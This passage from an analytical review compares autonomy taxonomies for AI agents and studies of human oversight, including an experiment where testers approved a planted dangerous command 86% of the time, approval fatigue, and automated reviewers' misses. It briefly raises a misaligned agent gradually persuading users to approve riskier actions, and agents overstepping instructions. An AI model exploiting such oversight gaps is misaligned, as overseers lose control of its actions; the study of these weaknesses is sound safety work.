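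More fundamentally, the test measures the help an agent needs to reach T, while the framework defines autonomy by how the developer designed the agent to work. For example, a browser agent that accepts no input once it has started and completes 60% of its tasks would be at Level 5 by design. It would fail the first round of the test, and the later rounds would not help because the user cannot intervene. The procedure has no rule for rating such an agent, even though the agent needs supervision more than most.

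The person on standby also helps mainly when the agent requests it, so the record of help won't show silent defects that the agent missed. Feng and colleagues would allow another AI to play the user, which makes testing cheaper but removes the tiredness and distraction that make supervision hard for people. A human user's diary could be more informative if it recorded minutes spent and errors missed as well as the kind of help given.

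### What an autonomy certificate would certify

One reason to measure an agent's level is to let an independent body certify it. Feng and colleagues propose that a developer give this body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", a written argument, with evidence, that the agent operates at a given level and no higher. The body could be a company, a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, or a non-profit such as the AI model evaluator METR. It would run its own private tests, then either issue a certificate or send the case back for revision.

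The certificate would state the highest level at which the agent may operate with a particular model, prompts and tools in a particular environment. The developer would have to renew it after changing any of these. For instance, a new tool that can alter a database adds situations in which the agent should ask for approval. Other developers and agents could read the certificate before working with the agent. This might prevent someone from building a team of only Level 1 agents, which would all wait for instructions.

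Feng and colleagues also think certificates could help direct safety testing. Evaluators might focus on long-term planning in a Level 4 or 5 agent, and on when and how a Level 2 or 3 agent asks for feedback. A certificate could also support a broader argument that an agent is safe, for example because a Level 3 agent will consult its user before acting.

That argument works only if the user can give a good answer. The certificate would cover the agent's part in the exchange, but not who answers, what they know or how many other requests they are handling. If an experienced developer left and a new employee took over the approvals, the agent would keep its certificate because its model, tools and environment had not changed.

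The certificate would also leave much of the user's workload unspecified. A Level 4 user may set the conditions for approval, so one company could ask for a prompt before every payment and another only for payments above $10,000. Feng and colleagues give the example of a Level 5 agent that can earn money entirely alone and a Level 4 agent that can do so after one simple approval. A safety test might treat only the Level 5 agent as dangerous, but they point out that the risks are similar if the user will just say yes.

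### The objection from cognitive demands

Mitchell and colleagues object that schemes like this leave out the mental work each role requires. They direct this objection at Feng and colleagues' five levels, the four-stage model of automation from 2000, and a scale that Mitchell and Ghosh had published with two colleagues in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025). That scale ranks agents by how much input the user provides and how much of the code the developers write.

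Mitchell and colleagues' main example is the approver, whose job they consider harder than it looks. The approver only answers yes or no, but they say a good answer takes expertise and foresight, and the approver must also keep in mind the agent's plan, goals, and current and past actions.

In the research example, the agent asks its Level 4 user to confirm a casual, bullet-pointed format. The user could answer from taste alone, but if the data are weak, a short list of takeaways will hide that from anyone who doesn't remember which datasets the agent chose. The user did not help choose them. The agent displayed its plan at the start, perhaps an hour earlier, and may have changed it since.

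Three other things make the approver's judgement harder. The approver is judging the work while hoping to receive the report soon. The information they need is spread across the agent's reasoning, tool calls and messages to other components, and some of it may change or disappear. The agent has also already made a proposal when it asks for approval, and people tend to agree with a suggestion they see before forming their own view, which psychologists call anchoring. When the agent asks a consultant an open question, the consultant may be less exposed to anchoring, so moving from Level 3 to Level 4 may make independent judgement harder even though it reduces the user's work.

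The argument is persuasive as an analysis of the task, but Mitchell and colleagues do not measure these demands. They cite interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues for the claim that current interfaces fail to support an approver's memory and awareness. Those interviews show that the difficulties exist but cannot show how much worse they are for an approver than for a consultant, which an organisation would need to know to choose between the levels.

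### How far the framework can answer it

Feng and colleagues raise this problem in their open questions for Level 4, where they ask how to prevent "meaningless rubber stamping" and note that disengaged users take less care over approvals. They also ask whether a misaligned agent could exploit this by gradually persuading the user to approve riskier actions. They recommend Level 4 for work with many low-stakes decisions, where it can spare people excessive mental effort and mistakes do little harm. A developer who followed that advice would not rely on a tired approver to protect a live database.

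It is also unfair to expect the framework to measure workload, since it does not claim to. Feng and colleagues wrote it mainly for people who design agents, and they describe their examples as sketches, not as recommended designs. It helps designers in practice to know that a collaborator needs a way to take over, or that an approver needs to set conditions in advance. Mitchell and colleagues' proposals also fit into the framework quite easily. They suggest, for example, that a person record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, and that the agent present related actions together so the person can judge them as a whole. A developer could build both into a Level 4 agent, which would remain at Level 4 but become easier to supervise.

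This defence covers the framework only as a guide to design, not its use in certificates or by organisations deciding how strictly to control an agent. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating the risk of agents that companies build for their own use, adopts the five roles and calls for more rigorous controls at higher levels. That is reasonable for technical safeguards, since an agent that never consults its user needs other protections. But it could go wrong as a rule for staffing, because a Level 4 agent that asks an expert question every ten minutes may need a more skilled person than a Level 5 agent confined to a test environment.

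One remedy is to make the person's ability part of the role. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a framework for AI in software security, separates human roles by their authority, the timescale on which they act and the competence they need. It says that an operator who cannot meet the role's conditions should not count as oversight. Under such a rule, an organisation that called someone an approver would have to show that they understand what they are approving and have time to consider it, not merely that a prompt appears on their screen.

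Even then, one set of conditions could not fit everything an approver does. The same person supervising the same Level 4 agent may have to confirm both the format of a report and the deletion of a customer database.

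## Is it better to classify each action than the whole agent?

A taxonomy can assign an autonomy level to each kind of action instead of one level to the whole agent. A coding agent could then read files freely, edit them subject to later review, and ask before deleting anything, so its supervisor could save their attention for the deletions. Such an agent is hard to classify with a single level. Cloud Security Alliance's *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* criticises one whole-agent scheme for failing to distinguish an agent that can write but needs approval from one that can only read but acts on its own.

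### The clinical autonomy gradient

In medicine, software has begun to prepare prescriptions and contact patients. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes a detailed scheme that classifies individual actions into five levels, A0 to A4.

Suppose a patient takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots but causes bleeding if the dose is too high. A routine blood test gives a reading of 3.8, above the target range of 2 to 3. The level names below are Liu and Liu's, and the other entries apply them to this example.

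| Level | What the system does | What the clinician does |
|---|---|---|
| A0 Informational support | Shows past readings and the patient's other medicines | Works out what is wrong and sets the dose |
| A1 Advisory decision support | Recommends a lower dose and a repeat test | Judges the advice and writes any order |
| A2 Human-confirmed execution | Prepares the new prescription and test booking, ready to send | Approves or rejects them for this patient |
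| A3 Bounded delegated action | Changes the dose and books the test, within set limits | Agrees the limits beforehand and handles exceptions |
| A4 Adaptive autonomous management | Runs the treatment for months and revises the plan as results arrive | Decides whether the arrangement should continue |

Liu and Liu call the step from A1 to A2 the action-enablement boundary because at A2 the system prepares an order that a computer can execute. The clinician decides at both levels, but at A1 they have to write the order themselves, which makes them think about the dose. At A2 they can send it with one click. They need the same knowledge to spot a wrong dose, but have less to prompt them to use it.

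The delegation boundary lies between A2 and A3. Beyond it, the system may act without anyone authorising the particular case at the time. This changes how fast the supervisor must respond. A wrong order at A2 does nothing until someone approves it, although waiting is also risky because the patient is still taking too much warfarin. At A3, the clinician must find and correct the wrong dose before the patient bleeds or develops a clot.

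Other medical schemes draw an important line in roughly the same place. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* treats the start of delegated execution as the critical transition, though it assigns one level to the whole system. Utah's AI policy office posted a draft law on clinical AI in November 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), the draft separates "assistive" systems, which take no clinical action without a provider's decision, from "directive" ones, which act first under an approved written protocol.

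Liu and Liu assign a level to each combination of task and action, within the workflow where the system will operate. An agent could send a patient a test reminder at A3, while sending a message that changes the dose stays at A2, and the same agent might summarise records at A0. The level depends on who has authority to execute the action and whether a person authorises each case. Liu and Liu also describe how strongly the system influences the decision, how far ahead its effects reach and how much its scope can adapt, but these do not determine the level. A recommendation that clinicians almost always follow could therefore remain at A1.

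A hospital using the gradient would keep two records. An "automation scope of practice" sets out what the system may do and under what conditions. An "autonomy safety case" links that authority to evidence from that deployment and to the remaining risks. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* also uses a scope of practice, but sorts tasks by clinical risk, ease of verification, urgency and how much they depend on a physician's judgement. Liu and Liu don't treat A4 as a goal, and say A1 or A2 may remain the right level for some work.

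### What counts as a review

At A2, safety depends heavily on the person who approves the order. Liu and Liu require the authorisation to be explicit, informed and specific to the case, and to come before the system releases the order. A clinician who approves 20 dose changes with one click has not authorised each case. One who doesn't know that the patient has just started an antibiotic that strengthens warfarin is not well informed. Liu and Liu also propose withholding, downgrading or suspending an action when the conditions that supported it no longer hold. On that principle, a clinic might go back from A2 to A1 while its warfarin specialist is away.

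*Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, a scoping review, points out that a signature proves only that a checkpoint existed. It says effective control also depends on whether the reviewer has:

- adequate information and time
- competence and independence
- a view of what the system is doing
- a practical way to interrupt or correct it.

*Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* proposes that institutions specify who reviews, when, what they can override and how they document the review. Utah's draft requires a licensed provider to evaluate "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reaches the patient.

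These conditions describe the demands on a supervisor much better than a role name such as "approver" does. An organisation can also check whether they are met. If the reviewer has ten seconds and no access to the patient's record, the system is classified as A2 but in practice has much of the freedom of A3, without the agreed limits.

Case-by-case review may fail even under good conditions. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes an experiment in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds with help from an AI that researchers made steadily less reliable. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to 58%, and only 12.5% said without being asked that the system had got worse. One group formed a view before seeing the AI's answer, much as Mitchell and colleagues recommend, and did no better. The experiment doesn't show how often case-by-case review fails in clinics,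 because it was a laboratory task with an unusually abrupt failure and 38% of the participants were still in training.

### Easy to check, cheap to undo

Software developers have simpler schemes. *How much can you delegate to agents?* (Yoon, 2026), a guide from the software company PostHog, sets a task's level by whether the work is easy to check and whether a mistake is easy to undo.

| | Costly to undo | Cheap to undo |
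|---|---|---|
| **Hard to check** | Level 0: the agent only assists | Level 1: a person judges each draft |
| **Easy to check** | Level 2: the agent does the work, with a safety check before release | Level 3: the agent works alone |

One PostHog engineer had an agent rewrite the program that interprets database queries. He barely read the code because he could check its output automatically. But every query at the company passes through that program, so the new version first ran alongside the live system and then replaced it in stages, which is Level 2. Another engineer changed an assumption built into all the company's feature flags, which turn parts of a product on and off. No simple search could find every place the change affected, so he did the risky part by hand and gave agents the routine work that followed.

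Yoon's two questions are useful because their answers affect the supervisor's job. Work that is hard to check takes more skill and attention, and a mistake that is easy to undo leaves a longer time margin. But Yoon overstates when he says the answer has nothing to do with the model, since the supervisor has more to catch when the model makes more errors. "Easy to check" can also mislead if it means only that tests exist. The delivery dates saved without a time zone would pass the shop's tests, and the developer can't undo that mistake until someone notices it.

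### Who answers for each permission

Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity specialist, adds accountability in *The Security Autonomy Matrix* (2026). The matrix has one row for each workflow in which an agent's mistakes would be serious or hard to reverse. Each row records the agent's autonomy, the person who answers for its actions, when someone can approve or reverse them, the remaining risk, and what would reopen the decision.

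Zeltser sets autonomy separately for each kind of action. In his summary for SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, he lists five kinds: read, write, send, spend and delete. Each can be manual, advisory, supervised, conditional or independent. He considers the move from supervised to conditional the biggest, because the agent can then act without a person approving each action. Liu and Liu call this point the delegation boundary.

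Zeltser's example is an agent that removes fraudulent emails from employees' mailboxes. It may read every mailbox without approval, but a person approves each deletion because a mistake could permanently destroy a legitimate message. The security team could instead have the agent move suspicious messages to a quarantine from which an administrator can restore them, and then let it handle routine removals without approval. Making removals reversible is probably the most practical idea in the scheme, since it makes supervision easier without asking anyone to be more vigilant.

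Every permission expires on a set date. The team can also withdraw it earlier, for instance if the agent removes two legitimate messages in a quarter, and should reconsider it after a significant change of model. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) goes further by making demotion automatic. An agent gains autonomy in a skill only with evidence of competence and a person's recorded authorisation, but loses it as soon as quality drops.

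Naming an accountable person makes it less likely that a permission will stay in force after everyone who understood it has left. But someone else may review the approval requests that arrive overnight, and the matrix has no column for how much time or knowledge that reviewer needs.

### One risk tier for the whole agent

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* instead classifies the whole agent. The assessor picks one of the five user roles for the agent, then scores it from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including reversibility, data sensitivity and the number of people a mistake could affect. The framework then assigns the agent a low, medium or high risk tier with a matching set of controls.

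A score of 3 on any dimension puts the agent in the high tier, as does the observer role, so that low scores elsewhere cannot average away a serious risk. ARC also calculates the average score and uses 1.5 as a threshold between low and medium. But the average can exceed 1 only if some dimension scores at least 2, which already rules out the low tier. Apart from the rule for observers, the scores therefore reduce to

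tier = max(d₁, d₂, …, d₁₂),

where each d is the score on one dimension.

Taking the maximum is cautious, but it hides which action determined the agent's tier. A coding agent that can irreversibly reset a database would be in the high tier even if it spent nearly all its time reading files. ARC also puts a typical decision-support tool there because it handles regulated data, although it only gives advice. The coding agent's supervisor has to stop a command in time, while the decision-support tool's supervisor has to judge whether the advice is sound. ARC recommends the same kinds of control for both, such as continuous monitoring and outside validation.

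Whole-agent scores may be no more consistent than per-action ones. The transaction agent in ARC's example makes purchases and payments, yet it scores 1 for action authority, which the rubric defines as "read-only or advisory". A score of 3, for full authority to execute transactions, would move it from the medium tier to the high one. ARC describes its scores as illustrative and acknowledges that users may interpret the rubric differently.

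ARC is more useful for decisions about the whole agent. A company needs one off-switch and one decision about whether to deploy the agent at all.

### When every step is harmless

Classifying actions separately also has a serious weakness, which Liu and Liu (2026), who devised the clinical gradient, illustrate in *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents*. In their example, a warfarin patient is travelling when a blood test is due. Under an approved protocol, an agent reschedules the test, continues the usual dose, tells the patient that the last result was fine and closes the task. Each action may be reasonable, but closing the task could remove the only reminder and leave nobody responsible for the new test. A supervisor who checked the four actions one at a time might find nothing to reject.

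The same thing can happen with a database. Deleting an old backup does little harm while the live data are intact, and a risky change to the live data can be undone while the backup exists. A developer could reasonably approve either request alone, but could lose all the data by approving both.

Liu and Liu therefore distinguish reversibility, a property of an action, from recoverability, which is whether people can still return the patient's care to an acceptable course. Recoverability depends on the patient's condition and on whether staff have reliable information and can respond in time. It can decrease while the agent does nothing, for example as the last blood test gets older.

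Liu and Liu's remedy is a list of unfinished obligations that the agent cannot close by itself, each with a deadline and an owner. A separate system tracks the deadlines and narrows the agent's permissions when too little time remains for a clinician to step in. In the warfarin case, it would block further postponements and dose changes but still let the agent try to contact the patient. To take over, the clinician would have to reconstruct what had happened and accept responsibility, not just acknowledge an alert. Liu and Liu think reviewing every small action may be impractical, and would concentrate human judgement at these points.

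ARC covers chains of actions and harm that accumulates, which a table of separate permissions can easily leave out. But a supervisor cannot tell from a single score for the whole agent when in the chain to look.

### The cost of finer categories

Action-level schemes also need far more decisions. A company with ten workflows and Zeltser's five kinds of action could have 50 levels to set and renew. He keeps the number down by leaving out workflows where mistakes would do little harm, and suggests starting with two or three rows.

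Even if each skill has its own autonomy level, it may also need a rating for what is at stake. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills for Healthcare* (2026) classified 557 skills, which are packaged instructions for particular kinds of work. It put 244 at the third of five autonomy levels, including 20 that drive clinical decisions and 87 with no clinical impact.

People may also disagree about which category an action belongs in, because a single terminal command can read a file, change it, send a copy elsewhere and delete the original. Raters who scored AutoGen applications from their code agreed least about what actions the agents could take. Nobody has established whether two hospitals would give the same task the same level on the clinical gradient.

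Finer categories also don't guarantee that supervisors will pay closer attention. They reduce what Osmani calls approval fatigue in *Agentic Autonomy Levels* only if they remove enough unimportant requests for the important ones to stand out.

On balance, action-level classes are the better guide to when a person should step in, provided that someone also tracks the actions' combined effect. I base this judgement on reasoning, because none of the main schemes includes a test on people supervising agents. Liu and Liu illustrate the gradient with documented systems and hypothetical cases, and say that independent evaluation must still assess how consistently people apply it, how much work it creates and how it affects care. Their proposal for tracking recoverability is also untested. Zeltser and Yoon offer practical advice with examples, and ARC has only illustrative scores. The heart-sound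 experiment did test people, but it compared ways of presenting an AI's answer, not ways of classifying its actions.

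## How much attention do supervisors of agents actually pay?

Most of these taxonomies treat a person's approval as a safeguard. Level 5 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the approver role, and level A2 of the clinical gradient all rely on someone considering a request before approving it. Several studies from 2026 measured how closely people look at requests from AI agents.

### One dangerous command in an ordinary session

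Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest experiment, which Anthropic ran to learn whether an automated check could match the people who answer permission prompts in Claude Code, its coding agent. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

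Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The automated check, a separate AI model that reviews an agent's actions, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic reports these totals and the number of disagreements in each direction, and the remaining entries follow by subtraction.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
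| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the check let through, about 5%. If the testers and the check had both reviewed every command, the catch rate would have been 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the check alone.

Testers also did worse as sessions went on, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed flat. This decline is consistent with either the vigilance decrement or complacency, since someone who has approved 50 harmless commands has good reason to expect another. The two rates come from different people, because each tester saw only one planted command. If people who click quickly go through more prompts, part of the decline reflects differences between testers rather than fatigue.

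The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had little to lose, and a developer protecting a real database might read more carefully. But the obvious danger of the command and the testers' knowledge that they were being evaluated should both have made them more likely to catch it. Each tester saw one dangerous command, which is enough to estimate the group's catch rate to within about two percentage points, but not to show how consistent each person is or whether people become more careful after a narrow escape. Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands the testers refused, so it is unclear whether those who approved the dangerous one failed to recognise the danger or were reluctant to object. The company also had a commercial interest in the result.

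### Why other experiments found higher catch rates

People did much better in two smaller experiments. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people who did not work in software as they supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions.

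| Experiment and type of prompt | People | Bad requests | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ordinary permission prompt | 1,053 | One per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 20 | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Yan, plain-language description of each action | 34 | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, consequences spelled out | 20 | 6 of 12 | 75.8% |

The two smaller experiments had short sessions in which bad requests were common. Someone who expects half the requests to be bad will read more carefully than someone who has just approved 50 harmless ones. Real use is probably closer to Anthropic's set-up in this respect, so the higher rates are better evidence of what people can do than of what they usually do.

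The experiments also differ in what they count as a bad request. In Yan's experiment, 30 of the 34 people who had to allow or refuse every action let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, while only 7 let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Nobody had asked for the phone call, but many users might welcome it. A low catch rate can therefore mean that people disagree with the experimenter about what counts as an error.

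The content of the approval prompt also affects how many bad requests people catch. In one of Hossain and colleagues' scenarios, the user tells the agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent later asks to send the auditor report.csv, which looks harmless unless the reviewer knows that the agent built the file from raw invoice rows several steps earlier. With only a short description, people caught 45% of the bad requests and took a median of 16.3 seconds per decision. A full chronological log that included the user's original instruction raised the catch rate to 67.5% but took 38.6 seconds. A prompt that combined the same facts into one statement of the request's consequence reached 75.8% in 33.2 seconds.

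The advantage of that last version over the log is uncertain. After adjustment, the 95% interval ran from 19.7 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. Its gain over the short description was larger, but average scores on the Task Load Index rose from 27 to 43 and people refused slightly more legitimate requests. All four kinds of prompt in the experiment would count as human approval in a taxonomy, although the share of unsafe requests that people caught ranged from less than half to three-quarters.

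Supervisors may not notice when they are doing badly. Yan let one group set rules in advance for which actions the assistant could take, which it had to ask about, and which it could never take. The group chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. When the assistant then asked about actions they hadn't requested, they approved two-thirds of them. They blocked fewer unrequested actions than the people who decided on every action individually, yet all the groups reported feeling highly in control.

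### Approving a prompt and approving a plan

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. But they reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval before starting work.

An approval rate of 97% does not by itself show that people are careless. If one command in 100 deserved refusal, a perfectly attentive supervisor would approve 99%. The planted command is much better evidence of inattention. Rejected plans don't always contain errors either, since a user may simply prefer another approach, and there is more to disagree with in a plan than in a command that lists files. Even so, a thirteenfold difference in rejections suggests that people treat the two kinds of request very differently.

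One likely reason is the information they receive. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that plans and side-by-side views of file changes give reviewers the most information, but the prompts most common in real products show a raw command on a single line. Another is that developers look more for misdirected work than for risky commands. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way, and 54% because it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach. Only 34% stepped in because it was about to run a risky command. A plan shows where the agent is heading, so it suits the checking developers already do.

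This is a problem for taxonomies that count both as approval. A Level 4 agent in Feng and colleagues' scheme no longer asks for comments on its plan, a request that people often object to, but it still makes the kind of request they usually accept. A Level 3 agent may get better supervision for that reason alone. The role names may also be hard to apply. Wu and colleagues first tried the five roles in their questionnaire, but people in the pilot found them difficult and slow to interpret, so they switched to a simple scale from close supervision to independent work.

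Wu and colleagues found that developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve more of their actions without close review. The study compared autonomy in 11 kinds of work with how often developers approved seven kinds of action this way, and the two rose together in 48 of the 77 combinations. In a separate set of 110 comparisons, autonomy was not significantly linked to the use of any safeguard. Developers of systems where failures could cause physical, medical or operational harm approved most kinds of action without close review more often than other developers did. Those who inspected line-by-line changes did so less often for four kinds of sensitive action. These are associations in self-reported data, so they do not show that inspecting changes makes people careful.

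Many permission prompts never appear. By June 2026, half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without asking, and nearly all of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts. If an organisation classifies an agent as "asks before acting", its own staff may therefore have raised the agent's autonomy above that level.

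Supervisors who engage more with plans do not necessarily exercise independent judgement either. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin gave 50 professional analysts a coding agent and a realistic policy question. For each of four analytical choices, a coin flip decided which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it had no influence. More than half then rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. The trial suggests that people can take part in high-level decisions and still leave most of them to the agent. It does not show that the analysts missed errors, since both options were defensible.

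### How reviewers change with experience

The 1,053 testers each worked through one session. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed people for up to seven months in 2025 as they reviewed pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) that AI agents had submitted to public projects. The data cover 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten such pull requests.

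Reviewers approved 27.9% of changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. The rise is smaller between the first and second halves of each person's record, from 30.1% to 36.8%. The approval rate rose for just over half the reviewers, fell for 28% and did not change for the rest. The average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

Agents might have improved over those months, or projects might have become less demanding. To separate experience from calendar time, Yu and colleagues fitted a statistical model for each of 343 reviewers, predicting approval from the date and the number of changes the person had already reviewed. More experience was associated with more approval for 65% of reviewers, while a later date was associated with more approval for only 46%, about what chance would produce. The models separate the two imperfectly,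 because a person's experience and the date always increase together and half the reviewers had done 17 reviews or fewer.

The median number of altered lines stayed flat, which makes an easier workload less likely, though the length of a change is an imperfect guide to how hard it is to judge. Reviewers had not become more lenient in general, since approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell from 37.8% to 29.1% over roughly the same period.

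Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, meaning that reviewers inspect less after many good experiences. They emphasise that the people whose approvals rose most also cut their comments most. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because reviewers have to explain the changes they request but may have nothing to add when they approve. Comments would therefore fall as approvals rose even if everyone read just as closely. The median time from submission to review also more than tripled, from 3.9 hours to 13.5, but that includes waiting in a queue and does not show how long anyone spent reading.

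The data cannot show how many errors reviewers missed, because nobody measured the quality of the code. If the share of sound changes rose by 14.5 points, even a perfect reviewer's approval rate would have risen by the same amount. If quality stayed the same, the extra approvals would include errors that the same reviewers would once have caught. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that all the main agents received updates during the period, so reviewers may have been right to trust them more. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against reading repeated approval as growing trust, since it may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving.

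### Can asking more often make an agent less safe?

If each request uses up some of a supervisor's attention, asking about everything could leave too little for the request that matters. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, turns this idea into a model. A program gives each action a risk score. Actions below a chosen threshold go ahead automatically, and a person reviews the rest. The chance that the person catches a dangerous action depends on ℓ, the number of requests they have already handled:

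r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)),

where C is the number they can handle before tiring. With C = 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th request, 60% at the 45th, and 20% from the 65th onwards.

A dangerous action can get through because the threshold is high and the program never sends it for review, or because the threshold is low and harmless requests have already worn out the reviewer's attention. Turan ran the model on 125 coding-agent actions, most of them chosen to be difficult, and found that the fewest dangerous actions got through when the person reviewed only some of the actions.

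| Requests before tiring (C) | Best share to send for review | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Missed if the person reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

This study had no human participants. Turan assumed the fatigue curve and acknowledges that the result follows largely from that assumption. His model also starts with a perfect reviewer, whereas Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session. The study makes a limit on useful requests plausible, but it doesn't show that 64% is the right share for anyone to review.

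Anthropic's figures give a more realistic starting point for a rough estimate. Suppose a supervisor catches 17% of dangerous actions in the first 50 requests and 5% after that, and an agent attempts ten dangerous actions in a day. If a good filter sends the supervisor only 50 requests, including all ten dangerous ones, the supervisor stops 1.7 of them on average. If the agent sends 500 requests, with the ten spread evenly, the supervisor stops about 0.6. In this example, the supervisor catches nearly three times as many with fewer requests, but still misses more than eight of the ten.

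Filtering may not help even that much. In another of Yan's groups, a model screened the 18 actions and sent the person only ten, including all seven unrequested ones. People in this group blocked 53.9% of the unrequested actions, no better than the 59.6% among those who reviewed everything. This suggests that people don't necessarily read more closely when they have fewer requests to review. It doesn't refute the capacity model, because an 11-minute session is probably too short to tire anyone.

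Any filter also needs a definition of "risky". Turan gave the 125 actions to three AI reviewers, telling one to be cautious, one to be pragmatic and one to be strict about compliance. The pragmatic reviewer rated 87 actions safe, and the cautious one only 45. Organisations that classify individual actions are likely to face similar disagreements, although these judgements came from AI rather than people.

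### The case for an automated check

If people catch so little, a machine could answer the prompts instead, and Anthropic has largely adopted this approach. Its *Choose a permission mode* describes an automatic mode that is now the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and in a popular code editor. A separate model reviews potentially harmful actions and blocks the risky ones, and the agent then looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over the approvals.

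OpenAI has also built an automated reviewer for its own coding agent. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates its effect with 10,000 actions, of which 720 would previously have interrupted someone. The reviewer approved 713 of these and refused seven. The agent found an acceptable alternative in four of the seven cases, so a person had to answer only three requests. In a separate test on invented cases of agents overstepping their instructions, the reviewer refused 90.3%.

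The argument is strong for routine prompts. An automated check is not subject to fatigue, and in the planted-command experiment it caught more than six times as many dangerous commands as people did. Anthropic's usage data also support it, but less strongly. Among sessions that the company's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in automatic mode. However, users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

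The change also exposes a flaw in using autonomy levels to set supervision. A user who turns on automatic mode moves from approver towards observer, a higher level of autonomy in Feng and colleagues' scheme. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* would place an agent with an observer in its high-risk tier, whatever the agent's other scores. Yet the experiment suggests that fewer dangerous commands would run in automatic mode than when the user was approving them.

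### What remains for people

The experiment compared the check with people clicking through a stream of prompts, not with people who read each one carefully. Anthropic's earlier account, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, calls switching to the check "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. In the evaluation reported there, the check missed 17% of 52 real actions where the agent had gone too far. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

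In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the automated check recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A request to "clean up the PR", for instance, does not authorise an agent to overwrite the project's history. The person who wrote the request is better placed than the check to know what they meant. Some of the 52 test cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action, so these refusals helped show where the check was failing.

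The check also covers only part of what supervisors are responsible for. Anthropic designed it to stop actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment, and ordinary edits to files within a project bypass it. In the online shop, it would review the command that resets the live database, but not the edit that stores delivery dates without a time zone. Someone still has to look for defects like that in the finished work.

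Reviewers may also have more work to read. Anthropic reports that, among business customers, people who use automatic mode submit about 25% more pull requests. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% of developers already agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents produce. Removing permission prompts does not necessarily reduce the attention an organisation needs from its staff, since some of the demand may move to the final review.

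Willison (2026), a software developer and outside commentator, agrees in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that constant approval requests do not produce safe behaviour. But he points to the 11% of dangerous commands that the check let through and asks for more independent confirmation. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. A coding agent that cannot reach the live database cannot damage it, whether or not anyone is paying attention.

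Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and to use manual approval for sensitive work and unfamiliar code. This seems to conflict with its finding that people catch fewer than one dangerous command in seven. The two are compatible if carefully reviewing one important change is a different task from answering the 51st prompt of the day. That is plausible, especially since people reject so many plans, but none of these experiments tested it.

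Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer, Kai, who divides his attention this way. He uses automatic mode for all his coding, usually with three or four sessions open at once, and looks in when he needs to. When the agent reviews a colleague's pull request for him, he switches back to interactive mode and reads each review before it goes out. The developer of the online shop could likewise leave routine commands to the check and set aside time to read any change to the live database, along with a plain-language explanation of its consequences.

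## What skill does a supervisor need, and do the levels record it?

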